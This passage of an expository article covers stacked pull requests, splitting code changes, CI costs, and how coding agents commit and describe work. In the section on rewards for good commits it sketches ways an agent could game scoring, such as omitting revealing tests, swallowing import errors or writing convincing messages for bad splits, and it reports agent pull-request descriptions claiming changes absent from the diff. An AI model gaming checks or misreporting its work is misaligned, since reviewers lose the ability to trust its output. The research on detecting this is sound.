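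Stacks also do not work across forks, which are personal copies of a repository. Outside contributors to open-source projects usually work in a fork because they cannot create branches in the original. GitHub still listed this restriction in late November 2026. Python's core developers cannot use stacks either, according to a participant in *Could we use the new Stacked PR workflow?*, a discussion on Python's forum, because Python requires all pull requests to come from forks.

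### Splitting a change into independent pieces

A stack is useful only when the changes depend on each other. In the timeout patch, neither the fix nor the parser refactoring needs the other, so the author can open two ordinary pull requests against main. Stacking them would make one wait for the other. The release commit has to come last, because the changelog should describe work that has already merged.

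Google splits its largest changes into independent pieces. According to Wright's *Large-Scale Changes*, the company's infrastructure teams may need to update hundreds of thousands of uses of an old function or class. A single commit of that size would be nearly impossible to merge, because somebody is always editing one of the files. It would also be hard to test, since a failure could come from any of thousands of edits.

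The teams usually generate the edits automatically. A system called Rosie then processes them:

1. It divides the change into pieces, called shards, according to which project the files belong to and who owns them.
2. It runs every test that a shard could affect.
3. It sends the shard to a suitable reviewer, and adds others if that person does not respond.
4. It submits the shard when it has approval, without waiting for the rest.

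Google creates, tests, reviews and submits thousands of changes a day this way. If a reviewer rejects one shard, the others can still go ahead, unlike in a stack, where rejecting the bottom layer holds up everything above it.

This works only if the shards are independent. Edits that depend on each other, such as a function and its declaration in another file, must go in the same shard. To rename something, programmers can first add the new name and keep the old one as an alias. Each project can then switch at any time, and programmers can delete the old name once nothing uses it. This resembles the three-step switch from "local" to "sqlite" in the previous section. The extra steps make sense when 100,000 lines have to change, though they seemed excessive for the two-line change there.

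Rosie also depends on the edits being repetitive. For most such changes, one expert reviews all the shards, using a program to approve those that match an expected pattern and reading only the rest. Wright notes that when each project's owners review the shards instead, their review is often cursory because they trust the infrastructure teams. A program could not approve the four layers of the shopping feature this way, since each contains different new code.

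### Repeated tests

Every pull request in a stack runs its own automated checks. In an example from Schmitt's *Stacked PRs* (2026), correcting the first of four layers triggers new checks on all four. Schmitt works for CircleCI, which sells automated testing, but GitHub's *Optimizing CI for stacked pull requests* also says that a large stack multiplies the number of runs.

The number grows faster than the height of the stack. Opening a stack of n layers takes n runs. A correction to layer k then triggers a run for that layer and for each one above it, which makes n − k + 1. If reviewers ask for one correction in every layer, and the author makes them one at a time, the total is

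n + n(n + 1)/2.

A stack of four layers takes 14 runs, compared with five for a single pull request that needs the same four corrections. With 15 layers and 15 corrections, the stack takes 135 runs and the single pull request takes 16. The author can avoid many of these runs by making several corrections before each rebase.

GitHub suggests running expensive checks only on the top layer, which contains all the changes, or only on the lowest unmerged layer. Checking only the top layer is risky because a lower layer can crash on its own even if the complete stack runs. This would happen if the two "sqlite" edits were in separate layers. Checking the lowest unmerged layer avoids this risk if the layers merge one at a time.

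The extra test runs may be worth the money. Google's shards also repeat many tests, and Wright explains that the company accepts this because engineers' time costs much more than computing. A smaller company with slow tests might decide differently.

### What happened to chained changes in Gerrit

In their study of Gerrit, Belhouchette and colleagues compared changes in a chain with solo changes of similar size. They report that the chained changes took 2.6 times as long to merge and went through 1.5 times as many rounds of revision.

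The figure of 2.6 does not show the large differences between projects. The table gives the median number of hours from a change's first upload until the project merged or abandoned it.

| Projects | Lines changed | In a chain | Solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStack | 30 to 99 | 324 | 180 |
| Wikimedia | up to 9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Wikimedia | 30 to 99 | 20 | 11 |
| Wikimedia | 100 to 999 | 66 | 4 |
| ONAP | 30 to 99 | 25 | 25 |

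Chained changes were slower in OpenStack, about equally fast in ONAP for this size, and faster in Wikimedia if they were very small.

Some delay is unavoidable, since a chained change cannot merge before the ones below it. In ONAP, a reviewer told one author that a change could not merge because its parent had been abandoned, and asked for a rebase. But developers also use chains for difficult work such as migrations, which might take longer even without chaining. The comparison is also little help in deciding whether to split a feature, because it matches one layer with a solo change of the same size, while the author's alternative is a single change as large as all the layers together.

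Changes in the middle of a chain took longest. In OpenStack their median was 362 hours, compared with 270 for the bottom change and 324 for the top one. Belhouchette and colleagues call the middle a bottleneck, because those changes wait for the ones below and hold up the ones above. Another possible reason is that only chains of three or more have middle changes, and these longer chains may involve harder tasks.

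The study also reports that chained changes in OpenStack triggered a median of 10 to 14 automated test jobs, depending on their position in the chain, while solo changes triggered a median of zero. A median of zero is surprising in projects that require tests before merging. Chained changes plausibly trigger more test jobs, but the size of the difference may partly reflect how the researchers counted test results.

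### Context spread over several pages

A reviewer of layer 2 sees the search service but not the chat assistant that will call it, and may have to open layer 3 to check whether the service returns the right information. Later layers may also change some of the same code, so a reviewer could spend time on a problem that a later layer already fixes. Graphite marks lines that change again later in the stack with an orange bar, and its *Best practices for reviewing stacks* advises reviewers to click through to the later change before finishing the review.

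GitHub shows a map of the stack on each pull request, so reviewers can move between layers more easily. But they still have to remember what the other layers contain, and Baum and colleagues' results on working memory give some reason to think this could make some defects harder to find.

According to InfoQ, one skeptic responded to GitHub's launch by arguing that independent changes should have separate pull requests, and that reviewing dependent ones separately makes no sense. The shopping example suggests that this goes too far. A reviewer can check that the catalog rejects invalid data without seeing the product cards, though it is harder to judge whether the catalog stores the right information for them.

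### Small commits in one pull request

In *Stop Sending Tall PR Stacks* (2026), the Android developer Zac Sweers makes the more practical objection that even a fairly large pull request is easy to review if its author makes small, logical commits and the reviewer reads them one at a time. The shopping feature would then be one pull request with four commits. The reviewer would see the same four diffs, but the pull request would need only one set of checks, one approval and no cascading rebase.

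Sweers uses stacks occasionally and does not want to abolish them, but objects to tall ones. Sweers says a stack of 15 requires 15 times the testing and 15 times the reviews, and suggests a maximum height of about five. Alan West, a developer quoted by InfoQ, suggests three or four.

Sweers is right about testing, and 15 times may be an underestimate if reviewers ask for many corrections. The claim about reviews is less certain, because the number of lines to read stays the same, and splitting made no clear difference to review time in di Biase and colleagues' experiment. But somebody still has to open each additional pull request, recall the context and approve it, which nobody in that experiment had to do 15 times.

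Most stacks may be too short for the objection to apply. In 12 of the 15 Gerrit projects, the median chain had two changes. Some chains were much longer, including one of 98 changes in ONAP, and many of the long ones came from large organized efforts. In December 2018, for example, one OpenStack developer divided a code cleanup into 17 chains, the longest of which had 22 changes. Coding agents could make long stacks more common, since an agent can write 15 changes in the time a person needs for one.

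Supporters of stacks point out that GitHub handles individual commits poorly. Sweers complains that it steers reviewers to a page that shows all the files in alphabetical order. Corrections cause more trouble because, to keep the commits tidy, the author has to put each one into the commit it belongs to, which rewrites the history. Mozilla warns that GitHub can easily lose review comments when this happens. Hähnle (2020), in *Phabricator Maintenance*, quotes another LLVM contributor who says it is hard to see what changed between two versions of a pull request if the author has both amended and rebased the commits. GitHub's stacks reduce this problem for the layer being corrected, because the author can add a commit to it, but the cascading rebase still rewrites every layer above.

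A stack also lets the finished parts merge early. If the reviewers approve the catalog but disagree about the product cards, layer 1 can merge while the discussion continues. With four commits in one pull request, the catalog has to wait unless the author moves it to its own pull request.

The choice also depends on how a project merges. Many teams squash each pull request into one commit, which would combine Sweers's four small commits into one, while a stack of four pull requests would leave four commits on main. In a project that keeps the original commits, Sweers's method gives nearly the same history with less work.

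A reasonable compromise is to use small commits by default and start a new layer only when somebody needs to review or merge that part separately. For example, layers 3 and 4 of the shopping feature could be two commits in one pull request unless different people are responsible for the chat and the cards.

### GitHub's adoption figures

When GitHub released stacks to everyone in October, it reported that repositories using them had merged 9% more code than their peers since the public preview began about ten weeks earlier. It also reported that more than two thirds of the top 1% of repositories were using stacks, and that their time to merge had improved by 5%. The 5% improvement applies only to these top repositories, not to stack users in general.

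GitHub does not explain how it chose the peers, defined the top 1% of repositories, or measured merged code. If the peers merged 1,000 lines, stack users merged 1,090, but stack users may have been merging more before they started using stacks.

The repositories also chose whether to use the feature. A team that began using coding agents that summer would have had more code to merge and more reason to try stacks, so the agents could account for the additional code even if stacks had no effect. Andy Merryman, the chief technology officer of TED, described a similar situation in GitHub's announcement of the public preview. He said that AI had made TED's developers more productive, their pull requests had grown too large for reviewers, and the company had adopted stacks in response. He also said that stacks made reviews faster and more accurate, but GitHub published this to promote the feature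 and gave no measurements.

If GitHub measured each pull request separately, splitting alone could also explain the 5% improvement. Suppose a large pull request takes 40 hours to merge. If its author instead opens four layers together and they merge after 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours, the average time to merge falls to 25 hours, although users still wait 40 hours for the complete feature.

GitHub could have learned more from the waiting list for its private preview. Everyone on the list wanted to use stacks, so comparing teams admitted early with teams still waiting would have removed much of the difference in motivation. If GitHub had also picked the early teams at random and measured how long whole features took to merge and how many faults they contained, it could have found out whether stacks help.

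## Prompting and training agents to commit in small steps

A coding agent can make small commits by planning the parts of a change and committing each one as it goes, or by finishing the whole change and then dividing it. Developers already ask for both in prompts, but there is little evidence on how well agents follow such instructions. There also seems to be no published work on training a model to divide its own changes well.

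### Committing along the way or splitting afterwards

An agent might try to fix a timeout by raising a limit, find that this doesn't help, and then write the correct fix. If it commits each attempt, the history includes the failed one and its removal. Lin and colleagues tested agents on finished patches partly because a messy history may result from an early misunderstanding between the user and the agent, rather than from the agent being bad at organizing a change.

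The initial plan can also be wrong. In the shopping example, an agent writing the chat assistant might discover that the catalog has no prices. To keep the layers separate, it has to return to the catalog branch, add the prices there and rebase the branches above it.

An agent that waits until the end to commit has the finished code, but must work out what each edit was for. In AtomicCommitBench, the agents had only the diff and the old code, and even the best agent's splits often differed from the developers'. This should be easier for an agent splitting its own patch if it can still read the user's requests. Splitting at the end also creates intermediate versions of the code that nobody has tested, so RucTangle runs each one.

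An agent can also combine the two methods by committing often while it works, then cleaning up the history before review. The developer Simon Willison writes that agents are "really good at using Git's advanced history rewriting features". His examples include removing one file from a commit and combining several commits into one. Deciding which edits belong together is harder than these mechanical operations.

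### GitHub's instructions for building stacks

GitHub publishes a skill called *gh-stack* for its command-line tool for stacks. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In this one, GitHub favors planning first: "Do not implement every concern on trunk and split it later." (The trunk is usually the main branch.) GitHub also advertises the skill for breaking up large diffs.

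Much of the skill is about avoiding commands that open a menu, since an agent could hang there forever waiting for a person to respond. The command for reordering or removing layers works only through such a menu, so an agent has to dissolve a stack and create it again to rearrange it. A bad plan is therefore harder for an agent to fix than for a human.

An older version of GitHub's *gh-stack* has more advice on where to divide the work. It tells the agent to start a new layer when:

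- it moves from backend to frontend work
- it moves from core logic to tests or documentation
- different people will review the next edits
- the current pull request is already large enough.

The rule about tests conflicts with the skill's example, which commits login code and its tests to the same layer. The example is better than the rule, at least by Google's standards.

GitHub's advice on choosing what to commit is also inconsistent. The older skill tells agents to select files deliberately and not to default to a shortcut that commits every changed file. *Typical Workflows* recommends that shortcut for speed. The shortcut could suit a person who has made only one change, but an agent that has also refactored something nearby would put both changes in one commit.

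GitHub's tutorial *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests* suggests prompts for developers, such as "Review my planned layers and flag any that are too large". It sets no line limit, but says that each layer should be "a quick read" and that one that seems to need a long description is probably too big. A skill for splitting finished branches, which ericmjl describes in *Stacked PR Decomposition*, has a more specific target of about five minutes of review per pull request. At SmartBear's maximum speed of 500 lines an hour, that is about 40 lines. At the same speed, the layers of GitHub's shopping feature would take more than 50 minutes each if they average 430 lines.

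In the shopping example, GitHub assigns the catalog to one agent, the search service to another, and the two layers that users see to a third. Each agent commits a layer only when all the checks pass, and the developer also tries the search service by hand before its agent commits it. This should keep every layer runnable if the checks are good, but an agent that writes the tests for its own layer could make them too easy to pass.

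GitHub doesn't compare agents with and without the skill. Its adoption figures cover everyone who uses stacks, so they don't show whether the skill helps agents. At least one company, Rootly, tried agent-made stacks and failed.

### Commits as save points

Anthropic, which makes Claude, recommends frequent commits for a different reason. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, so a task that lasts hours or days must span several sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes instructions and supporting software for such tasks.

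In one test, Anthropic asked for a copy of its own chat website. According to a summary by ZenML, the first agent turned the request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and marked them all as failing. In every later session, an agent had to:

- work on only one feature
- commit it with a descriptive message
- update a progress file
- leave the code in a state that could merge.

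If something went wrong, the agent could use Git to go back to working code. These commits are more useful to the next session than to a human reviewer, and they need not be atomic. If a feature requires a refactoring and a bug fix, the agent could put all three in one commit and still follow the instructions.

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that the design of such a setup substantially affects how well agents handle long tasks. This claim is about the whole setup, and committing after each feature was only one part of it.

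### Instruction files and how often agents follow them

Developers can also put standing instructions in a file in the repository, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories.

The commit rules that Zarzycki highlights mostly concern message format. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require the Conventional Commits format or something similar, and 10.0% limit the length of the first line. None of the highlighted rules concerns how much a commit should contain. By contrast, about half of the projects with instruction files tell agents to verify their work before declaring it done. But 74% of all the instructions come without a reason. Reasons could matter for commits, because an agent that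 knows a commit must be easy to undo has some basis for deciding unclear cases.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa et al., 2026) measured whether agents follow these files. The researchers collected 6,541 agent commits from 268 repositories, along with the instructions in force at the time. They had a language model write small programs to check whether a commit obeyed a given instruction. They kept a program only if it passed enough test cases and a second, independently written program supported it.

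Agents followed instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. Compliance also varied by agent and by type of instruction. A commit can comply by coincidence if the agent would have used the required format anyway.

We can probably learn little about atomic commits from these results. A program can easily check whether a message begins with "fix:", but not whether a commit has one purpose. There seems to be no published compliance rate for an instruction to keep commits small or single-purpose.

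Specific instructions may work better than general ones. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used tools named in an instruction file far more often than other tools. Telling an agent to run `gh stack add` before starting the search service might therefore work better than asking it to keep commits small. In the same experiment, instruction files written by developers slightly raised the agents' success rate and files written by language models slightly lowered it, while costs rose by about 20%.

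It is also unclear how long the instructions should be. One guide recommends staying under about 300 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that no controlled comparison supports this.

GitHub has made its newer skill much shorter than the old one and moved the details to separate files, which the agent opens only when it needs them.

### An agent that refused to leave a migration half finished

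Small steps are hardest when a change affects many files that depend on each other. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes such a change to a coding assistant with 717,725 lines of code. The assistant stopped generating an answer if the user closed the panel displaying it. Abenhaïm wanted the answer to continue in the background and reappear when the panel reopened, but much of the code relied on the panel staying open.

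The agent first wrote a specification and checked it against the code in 14 rounds, by the end of which the specification covered 160 files. When Abenhaïm told the agent to implement it, the agent changed nothing, explaining that "a partial implementation would have left the repository in an inconsistent state". It then proposed ten steps. Abenhaïm asked for three instead, and the agent completed them in under two and a half hours, with a human confirming each step.

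The agent's refusal fits the definition of an atomic commit, since half a migration is not complete in itself. But the specification required an all-or-nothing change, so the agent was following its instructions. It also agreed to work in three steps, although the code was presumably inconsistent after the first two, so it probably objected to stopping partway rather than to leaving the code temporarily broken.

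All three steps went in as a single commit, which changed 189 files, added 23,663 lines and deleted 11,850. The agent fixed compilation and test errors only after the third step, so the code may not have run after the first two. If a fault from these steps appears later, bisect can trace it only to this commit as a whole. Abenhaïm did commit one large refactoring separately beforehand. It moved existing code into a reusable module and changed 99 files.

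After 17 more rounds of checking, the program worked the first time a person ran it, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions. The project took three days and cost $2,430. This is a single case, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent. It shows that an agent can complete a change of this size without small commits, but it doesn't rule out that small commits were possible. Google's method of adding new code beside the old and switching over gradually might have worked, though the timing problems of reopening a live panel would have made it difficult.

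### What current training rewards

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a typical reward for coding. A scoring program resets the repository to its original state, applies the agent's patch, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if the tests for the issue now pass and the tests that passed before still do, and 0 otherwise.

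The program scores only the final patch, so an agent gets the same score whether it reaches that code in eight clean commits or a single one. Training of this kind doesn't reward a model for organizing its commit history.

Other training uses real commits as examples. CommitPackFT is a filtered collection of commits from GitHub. *AgentPack* (2025), by Zi, Wu and colleagues, contains 1.8 million code edits that Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor Agent made with humans between April and October 2025. The researchers fine-tuned models for code editing on it, and they value the agents' descriptions for often being much more detailed than human commit messages.

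Training a model on commits does not necessarily teach it to produce good ones. A model trained on pairs of descriptions and edits learns to write the edit that fits a description, so if the original commit combined a fix with a refactoring, the model learns to combine them too. Agents' pull requests also tend to have fewer commits than those written by people, so training on them could make agents more likely to deliver all their changes at once.

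To learn how to divide a change, a model needs examples that pair a whole change with the commits someone divided it into. Lin and colleagues' method could supply them. They found 2,558 suitable runs of commits in ten projects, and the same search across thousands of projects could produce a large training set. Some of the changes would be badly divided, so the examples would need filtering.

### LintSeq and training on small valid steps

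In *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) trained models to write programs in small steps. They point out that commits show how often programmers save their code, which may differ from how they write it. Their method, LintSeq, therefore generates a synthetic sequence of edits for a finished program. It uses a linter, a tool that finds errors in code without running it.

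1. Delete a random line from the program.
2. Run the linter, and delete any lines that now cause new errors.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Reverse the sequence, so that each deletion becomes an addition.

This three-line program shows how it works:

```
1  RATE = 0.2
2  def tax(pay): return pay * RATE
3  def report(pay): print(tax(pay))
```

Line 2 needs line 1, and line 3 needs line 2. If LintSeq deletes line 2 first, line 3 has to go as well. The possible results are:

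| Deletions | Edits after reversal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 2, then 1 | add 1, add 2, add 3 | 1/6 |
| 3, then 1 and 2 | add 1 and 2, add 3 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3, then 1 | add 1, add 2 and 3 | 1/3 |
| all three at once | add everything | 1/3 |

None of LintSeq's edits introduces new linter errors, but the divisions between them are random. A third of the time, a single edit contains the whole program. LintSeq therefore teaches a model to write code in an order that respects dependencies, but not to separate code by purpose.

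Piterbarg and colleagues applied LintSeq to about 88,900 Python programs and compared models trained on the edits with models trained on the complete programs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, their smallest model solved 12.8% of the problems on the first try when trained on edits and 9.1% when trained on complete programs, a difference not much larger than the margin of error. The gain was clearer with ten tries per problem, where training on edits raised the share solved at least once from 13.5% to 20.6%. Larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, improved by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points on four sets of tasks.

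When the researchers divided the programs at random instead of using the linter, their two smallest models solved 24% to 30% fewer problems on the first try than with LintSeq. However, the LintSeq models' finished programs for HumanEval had linter errors more often than those of models with ordinary training.

These results are encouraging for small steps, but the steps are still very different from commits in a real repository. LintSeq can only add lines, while most changes to existing code also delete some. A linter also misses many problems. For example, it would probably accept a version with only one of the two "sqlite" edits, even though that version crashes when it loads.

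### What a reward for good commits could measure

A reward for commit structure must be based on something a program can measure, and every simple measure is easy to game. An agent rewarded for commits that apply in order can make one giant commit, and an agent rewarded for small commits can make a separate commit for each hunk.

The table scores six ways of dividing the timeout patch to show what happens when a reward combines several measures. All six replay, and all six load after every commit if the type change comes before the fix, so each scores 1 for replay and 1 for running. Containment is 1 if exactly one commit makes the timeout test fail when undone, and 0 if several do. ARI measures agreement with the developer's grouping. The last two columns give the average and the product of the four scores.

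| History | Largest commit | Containment | ARI | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's grouping | 3 hunks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything in one commit | 6 hunks | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Everything but the changelog in one commit | 5 hunks | 1 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| One commit per hunk | 1 hunk | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fix, type change and test in separate commits | 2 hunks | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0 |
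| Refactoring grouped with the release | 3 hunks | 1 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Averaging the four scores is a bad idea because one giant commit gets 0.75, more than the history with separate commits for the fix, the type change and the test, even though a maintainer could reasonably accept that history. Multiplying the scores gives the giant commit zero, but also the acceptable history. A reward could instead require the replay and running checks to pass, without giving points for them, and give partial credit for the other two. It would still have to withhold the containment credit from giant commits, because otherwise an agent could earn it by separating only the changelog.

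Lin and colleagues' second measure, the share of tests that break when someone undoes a commit, helps with this. It was 9.4% for a single commit and 4.3% for GPT-5.4's histories. But one commit per file did about as well, at 4.2%, and rewarding low breakage alone would encourage an agent to make tiny commits. Rewarding containment would discourage this, because containment penalizes splitting a fix.

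The split in the last row of the table is the hardest to prevent. It puts the parser refactoring in the release commit, yet passes every check except agreement with the developer. Running the tests does not reveal this because the refactoring does not affect the timeout. A reward based only on running the code would therefore teach an agent to organize the tested edits and put the rest anywhere.

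Measuring agreement with developers has its own weaknesses. An agent can get a moderate score by making one commit per file, without reading any code. The measure also rewards matching the developers' habits, good or bad, and can't be used to score a patch that the agent has just written.

An agent that writes its own code and tests has more ways to cheat. It could leave out tests that would reveal a bad split, or add all the tests in the last commit so nothing fails earlier. It could also catch and ignore import errors so that a broken version appears to load. Running the project's existing tests after every commit would prevent some of this, particularly if the scoring program restores the test files first, as it does in *Li²SAO*.

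Training could have two stages. The model would first practice splitting developers' squashed patches, where the reward can include ARI, and then its own patches, where the reward would depend on running the code and containing failures. In both stages, it should earn nothing for a tidy history if the final code is wrong. Otherwise, the model might choose a worse fix because it is easier to divide.

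This would require many more test runs than ordinary training. A history of eight commits needs sixteen runs, one to check each version and one to test undoing each commit, while the final patch alone needs one. Containment would also often be unavailable, as it was for most of the cases in AtomicCommitBench.

A language model could judge the remaining cases, such as whether a refactoring belongs in a release commit. But if the judge also reads the commit messages, as it does in GitGoodBench, an agent could learn to write a convincing message for a badly divided commit.

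## Commit messages that explain the change

A diff shows what changed in the code, but not why somebody wanted the change, which other solutions they ruled out, or what later programmers must leave as it is. Reviewers need this information to judge whether the change is a good idea, and the commit message is a natural place for it because Git stores the message with the code.

### What reviewers want to know

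The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* tells contributors to describe the problem first, including its effect on users, and then explain what the patch does about it. Reviewers ask for similar information. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 900 review discussions that identified seven kinds, including the reason for the change, whether it is necessary, whether another solution would be better, and whether to split it.

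*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha et al., 2026) gives an example from OkHttp, a Java library for web requests. One commit message reads only "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN lets a client and server agree on a protocol). The reason was in two issue reports, which explained that the feature could crash programs on Android 4.4. One report also listed workarounds the developers had considered. Someone who read only the commit message might restore the feature without knowing about the crashes.

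### How often people give a reason

In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), Tian, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and online advice, and surveyed 30 experienced developers. About 93% of the developers agreed that a message should say both what changed and why. The researchers then labeled 1,597 messages from five Java projects. On average, 56% of a project's messages had both parts, 28% lacked the reason and 12% lacked the summary of the change.

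This standard is fairly lenient. A link to an issue report counts as a reason, and a message can omit an obvious reason, as in "prepare version 2.8.1". The message for the release commit in the timeout patch, {h5, h6}, would therefore not need to give a reason.

Sun and colleagues took 63 commits from the same collection and searched sentence by sentence for explicit reasons. They read the commit messages and any related issues, pull requests, reviews and code comments.

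| Information | In the commit message | Only elsewhere | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the change should achieve | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Why it was needed | 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Alternatives considered | 0 | 9 | 54 |
| Constraints on the solution | 0 | 0 | 63 |

Only 10 messages (16%) explained why the change was needed, although about 68% of messages gave a reason by Tian and colleagues' standard. Most of the difference probably comes from links and obvious reasons, which Sun and colleagues did not count. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) found a similar pattern in 277 changes to agents' skills, where 76.2% of the messages stated an objective but only 15.2% stated a necessity.

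### What agents write

Agents write longer messages than people do. According to *Agent or Human?* (2026), a randomly chosen Claude Code message has more words than a human one from the same repository about 85% of the time. The figure is about the same for Cursor and 71% for GitHub Copilot.

Longer commit messages do not necessarily include the reason for a change. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, used a classifier from Tian and colleagues' study to find messages that describe both what changed and why in the commits of 33,549 pull requests by five agents. The data came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests up to August 2025.

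| Agent | Messages with what and why | Pull requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 66% |
| Cursor | 63% | 67% |
| Devin | 57% | 55% |
| Copilot | 41% | 45% |
| Codex | 32% | 83% |

These averages give every type of task equal weight, however rare it is. Claude Code's average, for example, includes a perfect score for performance improvements that is based on just three pull requests. Codex's 32% average overstates its usual performance, because it scored only 19% on new features, its most common task. In tests on human-written messages, about 18% of those the classifier labeled good were not. More importantly, the classifier can detect that a message gives a reason, but not whether the reason is true.

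Other studies measure how closely the text resembles the code change. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, agents' commit messages scored slightly higher than human ones (0.72 versus 0.68), but agents' pull request descriptions matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 versus 0.88). A message that only restates the diff could score well on such measures.

### Descriptions that do not match the diff

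Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. Their program scored each description on three things:

- whether its length suited the amount of changed code
- whether the kinds of files it mentioned, such as tests, had really changed
- whether its wording suited the type of task.

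The program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. On 600 pull requests that the researchers had labeled by hand, the program found only 55% of the mismatches, and 74% of its flags were correct. If it did equally well on the whole collection, the true rate would be about 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. None of the program's three checks concerns why a change was made, so it would also miss a false reason.

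The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. In 45% of them, the main problem was a claim about changes that were not in the diff. Another 22% left out significant changes, as a description of the timeout patch would if it mentioned the fix but not the parser refactoring.

Projects merged only 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others. But Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged ones, and only 8 of those were merged. Without Copilot, the gap narrows to about 62% against 83%. Many of Copilot's flagged pull requests may have been abandoned drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A description of planned work that was never done would look like a false claim, and nobody would merge the pull request. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the task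 and the size of the change, so misleading descriptions may also put reviewers off.

### Whether reviewers reward good messages

Rahman and colleagues conclude that pull request acceptance does not depend strongly on message quality, mainly because Codex had the worst messages and the highest acceptance rate. Among the other four agents, those with better messages generally had more pull requests accepted, but four agents are too few to establish a pattern.

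*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) also found that message quality had little effect on acceptance or delay in 675 security-related pull requests. This is not independent confirmation, because the data again came from AIDev and the two papers share two authors.

One explanation is that people often don't read the messages. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent pull requests in AIDev, and visible human participation in only 16%. Some people may have read the code without commenting.

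*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests with more structured descriptions got faster responses and were finished sooner. (This is a different Watanabe from the one who studied Claude Code's pull requests.) But Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, so the finding may reflect other things about Codex. Its median pull request was open for 0.02 hours, or just over a minute, which leaves little time to read a description.

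A commit message can be useful even if nobody reads it before the merge, because a programmer may need it months later when deciding whether to undo the change.

### Two messages for the same fix

Suppose the three edits in the timeout fix work as follows. The old code rounded timeouts down to whole seconds. The fix, h1, removes the rounding, h3 lets the timeout type hold fractions, and h4 tests a timeout of half a second. An agent that sees only these edits might write:

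```
Support fractional timeouts

Let callers set timeouts more precisely than whole seconds.
```

Someone who knows why the user asked for the change might write:

```
Stop short timeouts from waiting forever

Rounding turned 0.5 seconds into 0, which means "no limit", so a
stalled server could block the program. Rounding up to 1 second
would be too slow for our health checks. A timeout of exactly 0
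must still mean "no limit", because background jobs rely on it.
```

Both messages fit the diff, but the first gives a false reason. A programmer who believes it might later decide that nobody needs such precision and restore the rounding, which would bring back the bug. The second message prevents this and also warns against rounding up or changing the meaning of 0.

A careful agent could work out from the old code that 0.5 became 0, but it could not learn about the health checks or that a blocked program prompted the request. Even with the whole conversation available, agents sometimes get explanations wrong. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, checked what Claude told its user during the 25 sessions it spent building a 21,000-line program. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem. These figures come from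 only one project and cover conversation rather than commit messages.

False reasons can mislead agents as well as people. One such message stalled a correct repair in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

The message also affects how an agent groups the edits. If the agent decides that the purpose is to support fractional timeouts, it might include the parser refactoring, h2, assuming that the parser has to read the new values. If the purpose is to stop the program from blocking, h2 clearly doesn't belong. Atomizer has a similar weakness, because it groups edits by the purposes that a model infers.

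Bad grouping also makes a message harder to write. With h2 in the commit, an accurate first line would be "Stop short timeouts from waiting forever and simplify the option parser", which fails Mercurial's test for the word "and". The test can misjudge a message, though. "Stop rounding timeouts and change their type" would fail even though it describes a single fix, and "Update session.py" would pass even though it could cover any number of purposes. Tian and colleagues excluded 52 commits with several changes from their study, and Sun and colleagues excluded the same kind of commit because it is hard to tell which change a reason applies to.

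### Lore: messages as records for later agents

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes a format for recording this information so that agents can find it. The first line says why the author made the change, and a short paragraph gives the background. Below that are labeled lines called trailers, which Git already supports. For the timeout fix, they might read:

```
Constraint: A timeout of 0 must still mean "no limit"
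Rejected: Round up to 1 second | too slow for health checks
Directive: Do not round timeouts to whole seconds
Tested: Timeout of 0.5 seconds (unit test)
Not-tested: Behavior on a slow network
```

Other trailers record how confident the author is, how much of the program the change could affect, and how easily someone could undo it. All of them are optional. Before editing a file, an agent would run a command to list the earlier decisions about it. It could then avoid retrying rejected solutions, and would add its own record when it commits.

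Stetsenko argues that this takes little effort, because an agent already has the information when it commits and people only have to review it. But Stetsenko acknowledges that they may approve poor records without reading them. A record can also become outdated. If the health checks are later removed, rounding up might be a good solution, but the trailer would still discourage it. Lore therefore includes a command that looks for old constraints.

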